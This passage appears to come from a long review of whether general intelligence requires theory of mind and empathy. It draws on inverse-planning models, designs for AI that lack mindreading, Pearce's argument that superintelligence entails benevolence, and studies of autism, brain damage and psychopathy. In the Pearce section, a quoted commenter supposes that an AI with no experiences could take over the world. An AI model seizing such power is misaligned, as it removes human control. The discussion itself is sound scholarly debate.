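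Language makes the discovery even easier. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) apply inverse planning to statements about what someone thinks or knows, inferring the goals, beliefs and plans that would explain the person's actions. People make such statements all the time, so a learner that can read only has to work out what "thinks" means in them, rather than invent the idea of a false belief itself.

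### What would stop a learner from reconstructing minds

If a learner never observes anyone's actions, then under the formula its prior assumptions about minds stay unchanged, and it may have none. Hubinger's STEM AI depends on this. In principle, the data could still include people, as long as everyone in it always knows where everything is. A model with beliefs would then predict no better than a model without them, and a learner that prefers simple explanations would leave beliefs out. People have the same preference. In one of the 2009 experiments, they inferred that an agent was making an extra stop somewhere on its way to a goal only when it took a real detour through that place, and they grew more confident when it repeated the detour. An engineer might therefore try to delete only the episodes in which somebody acts on a mistaken belief. This would be hard with any large record of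 human life, because such records are full of corrections, apologies and searches for lost objects.

A designer could instead forbid the learner from considering certain hypotheses, as in Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie. The observer that could not imagine Sally being wrong is a small example, and its mistakes illustrate how such a ban reduces accuracy. An agent that calculates loads on a bridge would lose almost no accuracy. An agent that has to work from the site records would lose more, because an entry such as "steel delivered Tuesday" reflects what the foreman thought had arrived. The learner might also get around the ban with the simplified belief-tracking that Butterfill and Apperly describe, such as a record of where each person last saw each object. The designer must then either allow this substitute, and with it some mindreading, or ban it too and lose still more accuracy.

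An agent might also fail to reconstruct minds because its inference is too weak. Inverse planning is harder than planning, since the observer has to search through many possible minds and work out what each would do. Baker and colleagues note that even planning for oneself under uncertainty has no efficient exact solution in general, although approximate methods can handle problems with millions of states. A limited agent could therefore solve physical problems but fail to understand people. This would be the resource artefact described earlier, and more computing power might correct the failure, so limiting an agent's inference is not a way to make it highly intelligent but ignorant of people.

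### If mindreading also does other work

So far, removing theory of mind has meant worse predictions wherever people are involved. The loss would be greater if the same mechanism also had functions unrelated to other people. Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, compares four accounts of how mindreading relates to metacognition, which is thinking about one's own thinking. Three accept introspection, a direct way of knowing one's own beliefs and intentions. Carruthers, a philosopher, defends the fourth, in which people find out what they think by turning their mindreading on themselves. The National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011) summarises his later version of the theory, in which a single mindreading faculty provides all our knowledge of beliefs, desires and similar states, both our own and other people's.

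Even if people know their own minds by interpreting themselves, they would still seem to know them far better than anyone else's, because they have much more evidence to go on. They can hear their own inner speech, remember what they did this morning and notice that their stomach is tight. They can also get themselves wrong. Some of the best-known examples come from split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In one case, an experimenter showed the instruction "walk" only to the right half of a patient's brain. The patient got up and, when asked why, said he was going to get a Coke. The left half, which produces speech, had not received the instruction and apparently made up a plausible reason, much as an onlooker might. This shows that people sometimes interpret themselves without noticing, though not that they always do.

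If Carruthers is right, an agent that cannot see that its colleague's information is out of date will also have trouble asking whether its own information is. It would still have beliefs and act on them, but it would not know that they were beliefs and could be wrong, so it might fail to check the date on its own drawings.

Carruthers's theory predicts that people who are poor at mindreading will also be poor at judging their own thoughts. Autism offers a test, since many autistic people find mindreading tasks difficult. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2020), which Carruthers co-wrote, compared autistic and non-autistic children and adolescents on an explicit test of metacognition and an implicit test that only some researchers consider metacognitive. The autistic group was less accurate only on the explicit test. Non-autistic adults then took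 both tests while doing a second task that required mindreading, which reduced their accuracy only on the explicit test.

That is what one would expect if explicit self-knowledge and mindreading compete for the same mechanism. But any second task can be distracting, so Nicholson and colleagues ran a third experiment with other kinds of second task to separate a general distraction from a specific one. Competition would not show what the two activities share, which could be mindreading itself or a more general ability that both need, such as holding one thought inside another.

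Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson (2019), in *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is*, found results less favourable to Carruthers's theory. They used post-decision wagering, in which people make a decision and then bet on whether it was right. People with good metacognition bet more when they are right. Among students and members of the public, those with more autistic traits had less accurate metacognition, as the theory predicts. But adults with an autism diagnosis were as accurate as other adults of the same age and IQ, although they took longer.

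Two of the researchers worked on both studies, so the conflict isn't between rival camps. It may come from the different tasks, or from age, if autistic people learn a slower way of checking themselves as they grow up. Carruthers could also reply that autism rarely removes mindreading altogether, and that these adults had enough of it for the task. If so, their results can't count strongly for or against him. Others read the autism evidence as support for one of the rival accounts, in which a single mechanism has separate access to one's own mind and to other people's. On that account, damage could impair access to other people's minds without impairing self-knowledge.

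The argument is weaker for machines. A program can attach a probability to each of its answers, and engineers can check whether the answers it marks as 90% certain are right nine times out of ten. The program can also search its stored facts for contradictions. Neither ability requires a concept of belief. The autistic children's normal accuracy on the implicit test suggests that people also have some self-monitoring of this simpler kind. So even if human self-knowledge depends on mindreading, a designer could build a substitute for at least part of it.

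The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber made a comparable claim in 2011. They argued that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade one another and judge each other's arguments, and only secondarily to help people think alone. By reasoning they mean producing and weighing reasons for a conclusion, which is narrower than intelligence. Someone who sees a glass about to fall off a table doesn't need reasons to reach for it. Their theory would explain why people tend to look for reasons that support their own views while finding faults in everyone else's.

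It would also explain why people often reason better in groups. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, and must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is the E and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose the E alone or the E and the 4. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of students who worked alone got it right, compared with 75% of groups that discussed it.

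If reasoning is for arguing, an agent with no idea of what others believe might reason badly because it could not anticipate their objections. But an ability can work without serving the purpose it evolved for. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm long before anything flew, and tropical birds fly without needing the warmth. An agent can solve the card problem without thinking about anyone, by checking which cards could break the rule. Proof-checking software finds errors in arguments without modelling an audience. Theory of mind helps an agent guess which objection a particular person will raise, which matters more for convincing that person than for being right. Humans may lose more than machines would by lacking it, since a child who struggles to follow other people's arguments gets less practice at having her own corrected.

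### Pearce's full-spectrum superintelligence

Another way to argue that intelligence requires social cognition is to include it in the definition. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher Pearce (2012) calls IQ tests "mind-blind". He thinks that humans owe much of their success as a species to mindreading, and that a realistic intelligence test for any social animal must therefore include social understanding and the ability to solve problems together.

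This is a reasonable complaint about tests such as matrix puzzles, but Pearce goes much further. He says that what he calls full-spectrum superintelligence must meet at least six conditions. It must perceive a unified world, have a self, understand other minds, tell what matters from what doesn't, and reason in and about many states of consciousness, including dreams. It must also have the ability that IQ tests measure. He thinks this last ability is the only one that faster computers will clearly improve.

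Pearce also believes that digital computers have no experiences, and he speculates that the unity of consciousness depends on quantum effects in the brain, a view he admits is not mainstream. His argument that understanding leads to caring doesn't depend on the quantum hypothesis.

That argument conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which allows for a superintelligence that understands suffering perfectly and doesn't care. Pearce acknowledges the sceptic's objection that some sociopaths have high IQs and know that their victims suffer. He answers that they don't know it well enough. Intelligence involves representing the world accurately, and other beings' experiences are part of the world. A system might represent the causes of pain and the behaviour that follows without representing what pain feels like. Pearce thinks a full representation would require something like mirror-touch synaesthesia,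 a condition in which people feel pain themselves when they see someone else get hurt. Anyone who felt everybody's pain as their own would not hurt people for no reason. He concludes that a mind with a full understanding of other subjects would care about them, and that ordinary human selfishness is partly an intellectual failure.

Pearce doubts that even a benevolent superintelligence would want meat-eating apes like us to continue in our present form. He suggests that it might convert each of us into "a blissful smart angel".

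One objection is that Pearce gets his conclusion from his definition. If full-spectrum superintelligence has to grasp every subject's experience, and grasping an experience means feeling it, then an agent that doesn't feel others' pain fails to qualify, but this implies nothing about what the agent can do. Pearce accepts that any definition of intelligence is stipulative. The website Qualia Computing published this part of his essay as *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*. A commenter who defended him there conceded more, saying that an AI with no experiences could take over the world and that its main limitation would be that it could not explore unfamiliar states of consciousness.

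This concession answers much of the question for anyone who wants to remove empathy from a machine, because the agent might lose nothing on matrix puzzles or on most tasks in a wide range of environments. Pearce may still be right that the agent would be ignorant of something real, just as someone born without a sense of smell doesn't know what coffee smells like. But that ignorance need not make the agent less competent, since a person who can't smell coffee can still run a coffee company.

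One can accept his definition and still doubt that knowing leads to caring. Knowing what a pain is like does not seem to require feeling it at the time. A doctor who once had a kidney stone may remember it vividly and understand her patient very well, yet be comfortable as she examines him. If a superintelligence did feel the patient's pain, it would have a reason to stop its own pain, which it could do by looking away or by switching off the part of itself that produces the feeling. It might also put up with the pain for the sake of another goal, as marathon runners do.

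The commenter on Qualia Computing tries to close this gap by adding the premise that a full-spectrum superintelligence would see through ordinary ideas about personal identity, such as the idea that each of us is a separate subject. On this view, a rational superintelligence would aim at the wellbeing of all sentient beings, because without real boundaries between subjects, someone else's pain would concern it as much as its own. But many philosophers think the boundaries are real. The premise is also about what persons are, so the claim that intelligent agents represent the world accurately does not support it.

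Another commenter, G Gordon Worley III, objected that the argument assumes a superintelligence would understand others as humans do, by reusing the machinery with which it models itself. Without that assumption, he saw no reason to expect the kind of empathy Pearce describes. Inverse planning is one way to understand people without such empathy. The observer in the kitchen worked out that Sally wanted chocolate without wanting any itself, and it could also work out that she was in pain without feeling anything itself.

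## Theory of mind and intelligence in autism and after brain damage

If an intelligent agent can do without social cognition, some people should reason well but have trouble working out what others believe. If general intelligence brings social cognition with it, such people should be rare, or should have found another way to reach the right answers about others' beliefs. Psychologists have looked for them mainly among autistic people, whose social understanding may develop differently from the start, and among adults who had an ordinary theory of mind until illness or injury damaged their brains.

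### The 1985 experiment

In *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) gave the Sally-Anne task to 20 autistic children, 14 children with Down's syndrome and 27 typically developing children. They included the children with Down's syndrome to separate theory of mind from general intelligence. These children had lower mental ages than the autistic children, so they should have done worse if the task only required a certain mental age.

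About 86% of them passed, as did 85% of the typical children, but 80% of the autistic children failed. The autistic children could all say where the marble really was and where Sally had first put it, so they had followed the story. According to *Theory of Mind Deficit versus Faulty Procedural Memory in Autism Spectrum Disorders*, Baron-Cohen and colleagues thought the problem was independent of intellectual ability because the autistic children performed on a vocabulary test like typical children of five years and five months, while the typical children in the experiment had an average age of only four years and five months.

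But the autistic children were about twelve years old on average, so a verbal mental age of five and a half was far below their actual age. The experiment showed that their theory of mind was worse than their mental age would predict, but not that anyone can lack theory of mind and have normal general intelligence. The result for Down's syndrome is also odd, because those children had an average verbal mental age of just under three, and typical children of that age fail the task.

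A 1992 study by Alan Leslie and Laila Thaiss makes the 1985 Sally-Anne result more convincing. Most of the autistic children they tested failed the false-belief task but passed the false-photograph task. It is hard to attribute this to the false-belief task being more difficult, since typical four-year-olds found the false-photograph task at least as hard.

Results like these became one of the main arguments for an innate mindreading mechanism. *Theory of Mind and Self-Consciousness* (1999), by Uta Frith and Francesca Happé, lists autism as evidence for such a mechanism and describes autism as a biological disorder that impairs only theory of mind.

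### A Fields medallist and two students

Testing whether high intelligence can coexist with poor mindreading requires people whose intelligence is beyond doubt. *A mathematician, a physicist and a computer scientist with Asperger syndrome*, a 1999 study by Baron-Cohen's group, tested two university students and a mathematics professor who had won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. All three had been diagnosed with Asperger syndrome, the term clinicians then used for autistic people without delays in language or intellectual development.

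All three did poorly when they tried to work out from photographs of people's eyes what each person was thinking or feeling. They could easily tell from the same photographs whether the person was a man or a woman, so they could see the eyes well enough. They also did very well on problems about how physical objects behave. Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues, in *Studies of Theory of Mind*, found a similar pattern in children with Asperger syndrome, who were better than other children at intuitive physics and worse at reading eyes.

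Even one case would show that this combination is possible, though three are too few to show how common it is. It is harder to say what the professor lacked, because choosing a word for a facial expression is closer to cognitive empathy than to following a false belief. Nothing in the result suggests that he would fail a false-belief test such as the Sally-Anne task. He shows that someone can be brilliant at mathematics and bad at reading faces, but an agent with no theory of mind would lack far more than the ability to read faces.

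### Why researchers dispute mind-blindness

In 1990 Baron-Cohen called autism a disorder of "mind-blindness", and he later wrote repeatedly that this applied to everyone on the autistic spectrum. Four of the twenty autistic children in the 1985 experiment had passed, so there was already evidence against this claim when he made it. By 2015 his group had softened it. *The "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" Test* describes mind-blindness as a theory on which theory of mind is impaired "to varying degrees".

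The psychologist Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau, a scholar of rhetoric and disability, think even this concedes too little. They argue in *Empirical Failures of the Claim* (2019) that the tests measure language at least as much as theory of mind. In some studies, vocabulary or grammar predicted almost three quarters of the variation in children's false-belief scores. In studies that compared autistic and non-autistic children, vocabulary predicted scores better than whether a child was autistic. Children with language impairments, epilepsy and cerebral palsy often fail the tests too. In some later studies, children with Down's syndrome did too, which casts further doubt on the comparison that made the 1985 experiment famous.

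Language can't fully explain the result of that experiment, because the autistic children had larger vocabularies than the children with Down's syndrome. But the role of language is still a serious problem for anyone who infers a missing module from a failed test.

Many of the early results have also been hard to repeat. In 1986 Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith tried to avoid the language problem by asking children to put pictures in order. Autistic children did well with pictures of a rock rolling down a hill, but badly with pictures of a girl who turns round to find her teddy bear gone. Gernsbacher and Yergeau found four attempts to repeat this result, all of which failed. They also reviewed more than a dozen repetitions of a study using Strange Stories, a harder test in which people explain, for example, why a character bluffed or told a white lie. The table gives the average gap between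 autistic and non-autistic participants in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean the autistic group did worse.

| Test | Original studies | Repetitions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Putting pictures in order | −1.71 | −0.04 |
| Strange Stories | −1.70 | −0.23 |

If scores are normally distributed, the average autistic participant scores higher than only about 4% of non-autistic people when the gap is 1.70, and about 41% when it is 0.23. The early studies had only 10 to 21 autistic participants each, and published studies that small tend to overestimate differences between groups.

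Gernsbacher and Yergeau overstate parts of their case. They point out that the confidence interval for the Strange Stories gap includes zero, but they use an unusually wide 99.9% interval. The usual 95% interval, calculated from their figures, runs from about −0.38 to −0.08, which suggests a small average difference. They also quote many individual studies that found no significant difference on false-belief tasks. With twenty children in each group, a study would miss a real gap of half a standard deviation about two times out of three, so these findings are weaker evidence than they look.

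The remaining average difference between autistic and non-autistic people is modest, and the two groups overlap a lot. Many autistic people pass every test that researchers give them. Defenders of the mind-blindness theory have replied that these people "hack out" the answers with language or logic, without really reading minds. Gernsbacher and Yergeau find it strange that people with communication difficulties should rely on language more than everyone else does.

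If the defenders are right, though, their reply supports the view that intelligence leads to social cognition, because a good enough reasoner could work out what Sally believes without the usual mechanism. Reasoning about beliefs deliberately would be slower and take more effort, so people who have to do it that way would probably do it less often.

Delays are better evidence that a person can have general intelligence without theory of mind. Typical children can tell by about age nine when a remark would hurt someone's feelings. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that children with Asperger syndrome learn this about three years late, despite normal IQs. For at least those three years, their general intelligence is ahead of their social understanding. Most of them presumably learn it eventually, so they are poor evidence that the social ability could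 be missing permanently.

### Difficulty between people

In 2012, Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, offered a different explanation, which he called the double empathy problem. When an autistic and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, psychologists usually attribute the failure to the autistic person. Milton thinks both of them fail, because their experiences and ways of reacting are so different that neither can reliably use their own to understand the other.

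*Beyond the Core-Deficit Hypothesis in Developmental Disorders*, a 2020 critique of the search for single causes of such conditions, cites research suggesting that autistic people's apparent difficulty understanding others may be limited to people who aren't autistic. Non-autistic people also seem to have trouble understanding autistic people.

This fits the idea that people understand others by running their own planning in reverse. An observer who assumes that everyone finds parties pleasant will misread a guest who leaves early because the noise hurts, and the guest may be just as puzzled by those who stay. Each has a working theory of mind that fits some minds better than others. Better reasoning won't help either of them much if they start from the wrong assumptions about what people like.

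Milton's account works best for tests whose right answers depend on convention or shared experience, such as naming an expression or spotting a tactless remark. It works less well for the Sally-Anne test, where the right answer depends only on Sally not having seen Anne move the marble. It also doesn't explain why many autistic children would pass the photograph task but fail the belief task.

Saxe asks why autism, which seems to have many biological causes, so often has the same effect on theory of mind. Part of the answer may be that the effect differs between people. Some autistic people may have real trouble representing beliefs, some may have trouble with the language of the tests, and others may understand minds like their own perfectly well. Averaging their results gives little evidence about whether theory of mind can be removed.

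### Tactless remarks and fluid intelligence

Studying people with brain damage is useful because researchers usually know that the patient once had a normal theory of mind. But damage, especially to the frontal lobes, often harms several abilities at once. María Roca, a neuropsychologist in Buenos Aires, and her colleagues have spent years trying to work out which of these losses can be explained by a loss of fluid intelligence.

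In *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* (2014), Roca, Manes and colleagues summarise their earlier work on patients with frontal lobe lesions, Parkinson's disease and frontotemporal dementia. These patients did badly on standard tests of executive function, such as sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning, but no worse than healthy people with the same fluid intelligence. On tests of social cognition and multitasking, they did worse than their fluid intelligence would predict. Roca and colleagues suggest that these extra deficits come from damage at the very front of the brain, outside the regions that support fluid intelligence.

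The same group gives detailed figures for multiple sclerosis, a disease that disrupts communication between nerve cells. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in multiple sclerosis* (Goitia, Bruno and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 patients with mild physical disability to 42 healthy people. On matrix puzzles, used to measure fluid intelligence, the patients averaged 9.2 and the healthy people 12.0.

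The faux pas test, which was used to measure social cognition, consists of twenty short stories. In ten of them, somebody unintentionally says something hurtful. For example, a guest might tell her host that she can't stand the curtains, not knowing that he has just bought them. To recognize the faux pas, the reader has to notice both what the guest doesn't know and how the host will feel. Participants could reread the stories as often as they liked, which reduced the demands on memory.

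The researchers first compared the groups directly, then adjusted the scores to estimate how the groups would compare if they had the same fluid intelligence. The last two columns give the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ.

| Test | Patients | Controls | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting (categories completed) | 5.1 | 5.8 | 0.007 | 0.186 |
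| Words beginning with P in a minute | 15.4 | 18.9 | 0.041 | 0.384 |
| Joining numbers and letters in turn (seconds) | 113.4 | 66.7 | under 0.001 | 0.062 |
| Faux pas (out of 20) | 17.5 | 19.4 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

After the adjustment, only the faux pas gap was statistically significant (F = 18.3). It also remained when Goitia and colleagues adjusted for fatigue or depression instead.

The contrast is real, but less sharp than the last column suggests, because a gap that is no longer significant hasn't necessarily disappeared. A rough calculation from the published averages and correlations suggests that fluid intelligence accounts for about half of the card-sorting gap and three fifths of the gap in joining numbers and letters, but less than a tenth of the faux pas gap (about 0.14 points out of 1.9).

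Other research on frontal patients also suggests that standard executive tests measure more than fluid intelligence. In *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, patients did worse than healthy people at producing words and at naming ink colours while ignoring the printed words, even after adjustment for fluid intelligence. *Fluency and rule breaking behaviour in the frontal cortex* likewise concludes that fluid intelligence cannot fully explain how well people produce words. So the frontal lobes probably support several separate control abilities, and a patient could lose one without losing much fluid intelligence. The faux pas test might depend on one of these abilities, in which case the loss wouldn't be specifically social.

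The faux pas test was also too easy for healthy people, who scored 19.4 out of 20, so it can hardly distinguish a good mindreader from an excellent one. When scores bunch together at the top, their correlations with other measures, including matrix puzzles, tend to be lower. In this study the correlation with matrix puzzles was only about 0.10, so the adjustment could change the result very little. A harder social test might depend more on fluid intelligence.

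Even if one accepts Roca's interpretation, these patients did not lose theory of mind while keeping their general intelligence. Their scores on the matrix puzzles also fell, by about one standard deviation. The studies show that the social loss is larger than the loss of fluid intelligence can explain, so something besides fluid intelligence must matter for spotting a faux pas. A score of 17.5 out of 20 also means that this ability was reduced but far from absent.

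### Patient G.T.

The reverse case would be someone who reasons badly but still understands other people. The closest example is G.T., a 62-year-old retired teacher whom Bird and colleagues described in 2004. A rare kind of stroke destroyed much of the inner surface of both her frontal lobes. Brain-imaging studies had repeatedly found activity there when healthy people thought about others' minds, so many researchers expected people with this damage to lose theory of mind.

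In *The impact of extensive medial frontal lobe damage on 'Theory of Mind'*, Bird, Castelli and colleagues found that planning was one of G.T.'s worst problems. In one test she had to divide her time between six small tasks. She got stuck naming pictures for over eight minutes and attempted only two of the six. She also had a poor memory, and for months she told false stories without meaning to deceive anyone. At home she sometimes cooked dinner for children who had long since moved out.

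Her understanding of other minds was mostly fine. She correctly arranged every picture story that depended on what the characters thought, and got full marks on stories about bluffs, mistakes and white lies. On the faux pas test she spotted eight out of ten, which was low but within the normal range. Healthy people of similar age and background averaged 9.5.

G.T.'s one clear weakness was in judging embarrassment. She read about people who had accidentally broken a social rule, and judged that they would be embarrassed in 10 cases out of 14, whereas healthy people averaged 13.3. In one story, a shopper takes a full trolley to the express checkout without noticing the sign. G.T. thought the shopper wouldn't be embarrassed because it was an honest mistake. She evidently understood what the shopper knew and intended, but not quite how it would feel when the cashier pointed to the sign. This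 may reflect a general dulling of emotion, which her husband's account of her behaviour also suggested.

Bird and colleagues were cautious about some of these results. Their test of moving triangles, which viewers normally describe as coaxing or tricking each other, had only four items about mental states. G.T. got two right and healthy people averaged three. The difference was not significant, but a four-item test would detect only a large deficit. Perfect scores on the easier stories don't rule out a small deficit either. Still, she was clearly much better at working out what a liar intends than at dividing her time among six tasks.

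Her general intelligence, though, was still about average. Her IQ was 102, and Bird and colleagues estimated from her reading of unusual words that it had been about 121 before the stroke. She sorted cards normally and did well at joining numbers and letters, the kind of tests that Roca's group link most closely to fluid intelligence. Her case therefore shows that theory of mind can survive a severe loss of planning and memory, but it doesn't show whether theory of mind can survive a severe loss of reasoning.

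### Damage where the temporal and parietal lobes meet

Dana Samson, Ian Apperly and their colleagues studied damage further back in the brain, at the temporo-parietal junction, a region above and behind the ear. They designed a false-belief test to make few demands on executive functions. Participants didn't know where the object was, so they didn't have to stop themselves from naming its real location.

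They watched a film in which a woman looks into two boxes to see which one holds an object. She leaves the room, and someone swaps the boxes. When she returns, she points to the box she thinks holds the object. The viewer has to realise that her information is out of date and choose the other box. The viewer therefore tracks her belief to find a physical object, much as an observer might use Sally's behaviour to locate the chocolate.

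In 2004 Samson and colleagues reported three patients with damage to the left temporo-parietal junction who failed this test but managed control trials that required similar attention and memory. They concluded that the region is necessary for reasoning about beliefs. In 2005 they described another patient, with damage to the right side of the brain that included the frontal lobe. He could follow someone's false belief when he didn't know the truth himself, but when he did know it, he tended to answer as if the other person knew it too. Apparently he could still work out what someone else believed but could no longer set his own belief aside.

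In 2007 the group gave patients false-belief and false-photograph tests with the same structure. Patients who did badly on the belief tests generally did badly on the photograph tests too. So at least some of them may have lost something broader than theory of mind, such as the ability to keep track of any belief or record that no longer matches the world. Such a patient would have trouble keeping track of what a colleague who hadn't seen Monday's drawings believed, and also of what last week's drawings showed.

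If so, this part of theory of mind is also part of ordinary reasoning, and removing it would impair reasoning outside social life too. The loss needn't affect performance on matrix puzzles, which contain no outdated information. An engineer with this impairment might solve every puzzle in an intelligence test and still make mistakes in the site records.

### Do these cases make a double dissociation?

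Two patients together come close to the kind of crossover between theory of mind and executive function that Davies looks for, which a single resource cannot easily explain. G.T. has poor planning and good theory of mind. B.M., whom Cordelia Fine, Jane Lumsden and James Blair described in 2001, shows the opposite pattern. He had damage to the left amygdala dating from birth or early childhood, and he did very badly on theory of mind tests but normally on executive ones.

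The comparison between the two patients is imperfect because different researchers gave them different tests. B.M. also had diagnoses of schizophrenia and Asperger syndrome, so the damage to his amygdala may not have caused his social difficulties. *On the (lack of) association between theory of mind and executive functions* (Di Tella, Ardito and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of 24 studies of patients with acquired brain disorders. The review concluded that theory of mind and executive functions are distinct but may share some mechanisms, which seems about right.

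Some people, such as the Fields medallist, reason well but perform poorly on at least some social tests. None of the patients above clearly shows the reverse, a normal theory of mind with very poor fluid intelligence. The cases therefore fit the idea that theory of mind is general reasoning plus something extra that can fail by itself. They are also evidence against the view that intelligence guarantees social understanding.

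IQ scores can hide a loss of fluid intelligence after frontal damage, because IQ tests combine reasoning with things like vocabulary, which patients mostly keep. In an early study by John Duncan and his colleagues, three patients with frontal damage scored much lower on a test of fluid intelligence than on a standard IQ test, while five patients with damage elsewhere in the brain did not.

Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, gave difficult matrix puzzles to 165 healthy people and 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain. Only the 146 patients with frontal damage did worse than the healthy people. But *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* mentions a study in which frontal damage did not lower scores on the matrix puzzles from a standard IQ test. Those puzzles may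 have been too easy to show a loss.

So when a study reports a frontal patient with poor social understanding and a normal IQ, the matrix score is worth checking. It would also be useful for G.T., whose IQ came from seven subtests, none of which used matrices. If her fluid intelligence had fallen a long way, she would be the missing reverse case. Her normal card sorting makes that unlikely, but the published scores don't rule it out.

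The results from Cipolotti and colleagues also suggest looking for a selective loss of theory of mind in patients with damage outside the frontal lobes. The 81 such patients in their study did as well on the puzzles as healthy people. If some patients with temporo-parietal damage can't follow beliefs but do equally well on hard matrix puzzles, they would have lost part of theory of mind and kept their fluid intelligence. The study excluded people with language problems, which are common after damage to the left temporo-parietal junction, so both kinds of test would have to be given to the same patients.

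### When the ability never develops

Patients who lost theory of mind as adults had used it for decades, so we can't infer from their matrix reasoning scores whether they could have learned to reason so well without it.

Bird and colleagues raised the same issue about G.T.'s social abilities. When people learn a sequence of movements, parts of the frontal lobes are active at first but become less active once the sequence is familiar and other regions take over. Similarly, the areas that G.T. lost might be needed to acquire a theory of mind but not to use one after sixty years of practice. Bird and colleagues suggested testing people who had damage to these areas early in life, though such people are rare.

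B.M. is relevant because his brain damage occurred so early. His executive functions apparently developed normally even though his theory of mind did not. But he grew up among people who understood minds and could explain things to him, notice his mistakes and teach him to read. The same is true of every autistic person in these studies. These cases are evidence of how intelligence develops when one person's social understanding is unusual and everyone around them has partly compensated for this.

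## Understanding others without feeling for them

Most of the people described so far had trouble working out what others think or feel. Psychopathy looks like the opposite case, in which someone knows that a remark will hurt and makes it anyway. If so, a person can lack affective empathy and empathic concern but have normal theory of mind and general intelligence.

Psychopathy is a group of personality traits that includes callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation and impulsivity. Clinicians diagnose it with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, mostly in prisons. Factor 1 of the checklist covers manipulation and callousness, and Factor 2 covers impulsiveness and antisocial behaviour. Lack of empathy is itself an item on the checklist, so people with high scores probably have little of it, and the more interesting question is what else they lack.

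### Scores on theory-of-mind tests

Researchers long thought that psychopathic people lacked little besides empathy. Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018), in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, note that most studies had found their theory of mind intact. But Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, combined 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found that people with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse on theory-of-mind tests (r = −0.126). Most of the studies that found no deficit were too small to detect one of this size reliably. The typical study had only about a one in five chance of detecting it, and a study would need about 388 participants to have an 80% chance.

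A correlation of −0.126 means that psychopathic traits account for less than 2% of the variation in test scores. In samples from prisons and psychiatric institutions the correlation was −0.107, with a 95% interval from −0.237 to 0.023, so the true figure could be zero or twice as large. Song and colleagues found no reliable difference between questions about emotions (−0.118) and questions about thoughts and beliefs (−0.146), although one would expect psychopathic people to do worse on the emotion questions if they had trouble only with feelings.

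The gap is wider for affective empathy. *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022) combined 477 records covering 142,692 people. It compared control groups with people who had high psychopathy scores and, separately, with people who had a history of antisocial behaviour. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, and negative numbers mean less empathy than controls. Affective empathy here includes empathic concern.

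| Group | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|
| High psychopathy | −0.22 | −0.40 |
| Antisocial behaviour | −0.43 | −0.11 |

If scores are normally distributed, the average person in the high-psychopathy groups has more affective empathy than about 34% of the comparison group, and more cognitive empathy than about 41%. Both are reduced but not absent. The second row suggests one reason cognitive empathy is lower too. Many studies of psychopathy recruit prisoners, and poor understanding of others may have more to do with whatever leads people to break the law than with callousness.

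Psychopathy may also be too mixed a category to give a clear answer. Campos and colleagues found that callousness was associated with lower scores on both kinds of empathy, but that boldness (traits such as fearlessness and calm under stress) had almost no relation to cognitive empathy (r = 0.03). *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025), a meta-analysis of 14 studies, found that people high in narcissism, a related trait, had somewhat less affective empathy (r = −0.134) but no significant loss of cognitive empathy. In contrast to Song's average, one recent study found that adults who described themselves as more callous did better on a test of interpreting social situations (Dolan, 2025, *Researchers studied psychopathy and mind reading ability. One result was particularly surprising*).

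The clearest selective loss is in the body's response to other people's emotions. Campos and colleagues describe a 2016 meta-analysis by Sylco Hoppenbrouwers and others, in which psychopathic people's heart rate, sweating and startle reflex changed less than other people's when they saw someone in distress. Psychopathic people showed no significant deficit in judging the same emotions.

### Cannot, or does not

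*Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* points out that studies recording psychopathic people's reactions to pictures don't show how those people could respond if they tried.

Harma Meffert, Valeria Gazzola, Christian Keysers and colleagues tested this in 2013, after the Dutch authorities agreed to bring psychopathic offenders to a brain scanner in Groningen. Medical Xpress' *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* (2013) describes the three stages. First, the researchers told 18 offenders and 26 controls to watch short films as they would watch a favourite film. The films showed one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. The participants then watched the films again and tried to feel what one of the actors was feeling. Finally, the experimenters did the same things to the participants' own hands, including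 slapping them, to find out which brain regions responded when they felt the touch themselves.

During the first viewing, those regions responded less strongly in the offenders than in the controls. When the offenders tried to empathise, most of the difference disappeared. Keysers and Gazzola concluded that psychopathy may involve a reduced propensity to empathise while the ability remains. They also suggested that propensity may predict better than ability whether someone will make sacrifices to help others. On this reading, psychopathy suppresses affective empathy without removing it, so it is not an example of an intelligent mind that lacks affective empathy.

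The result does not firmly support that conclusion. With only 18 offenders, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate deficit that remained after the instruction. Participants always received the instruction before the second viewing, so its effect is hard to separate from that of seeing the films again. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* also notes that the interpretation is somewhat speculative because all the evidence is neural. The offenders might have produced the brain responses by imagining a slap on their own hands, without any interest in the actor's.

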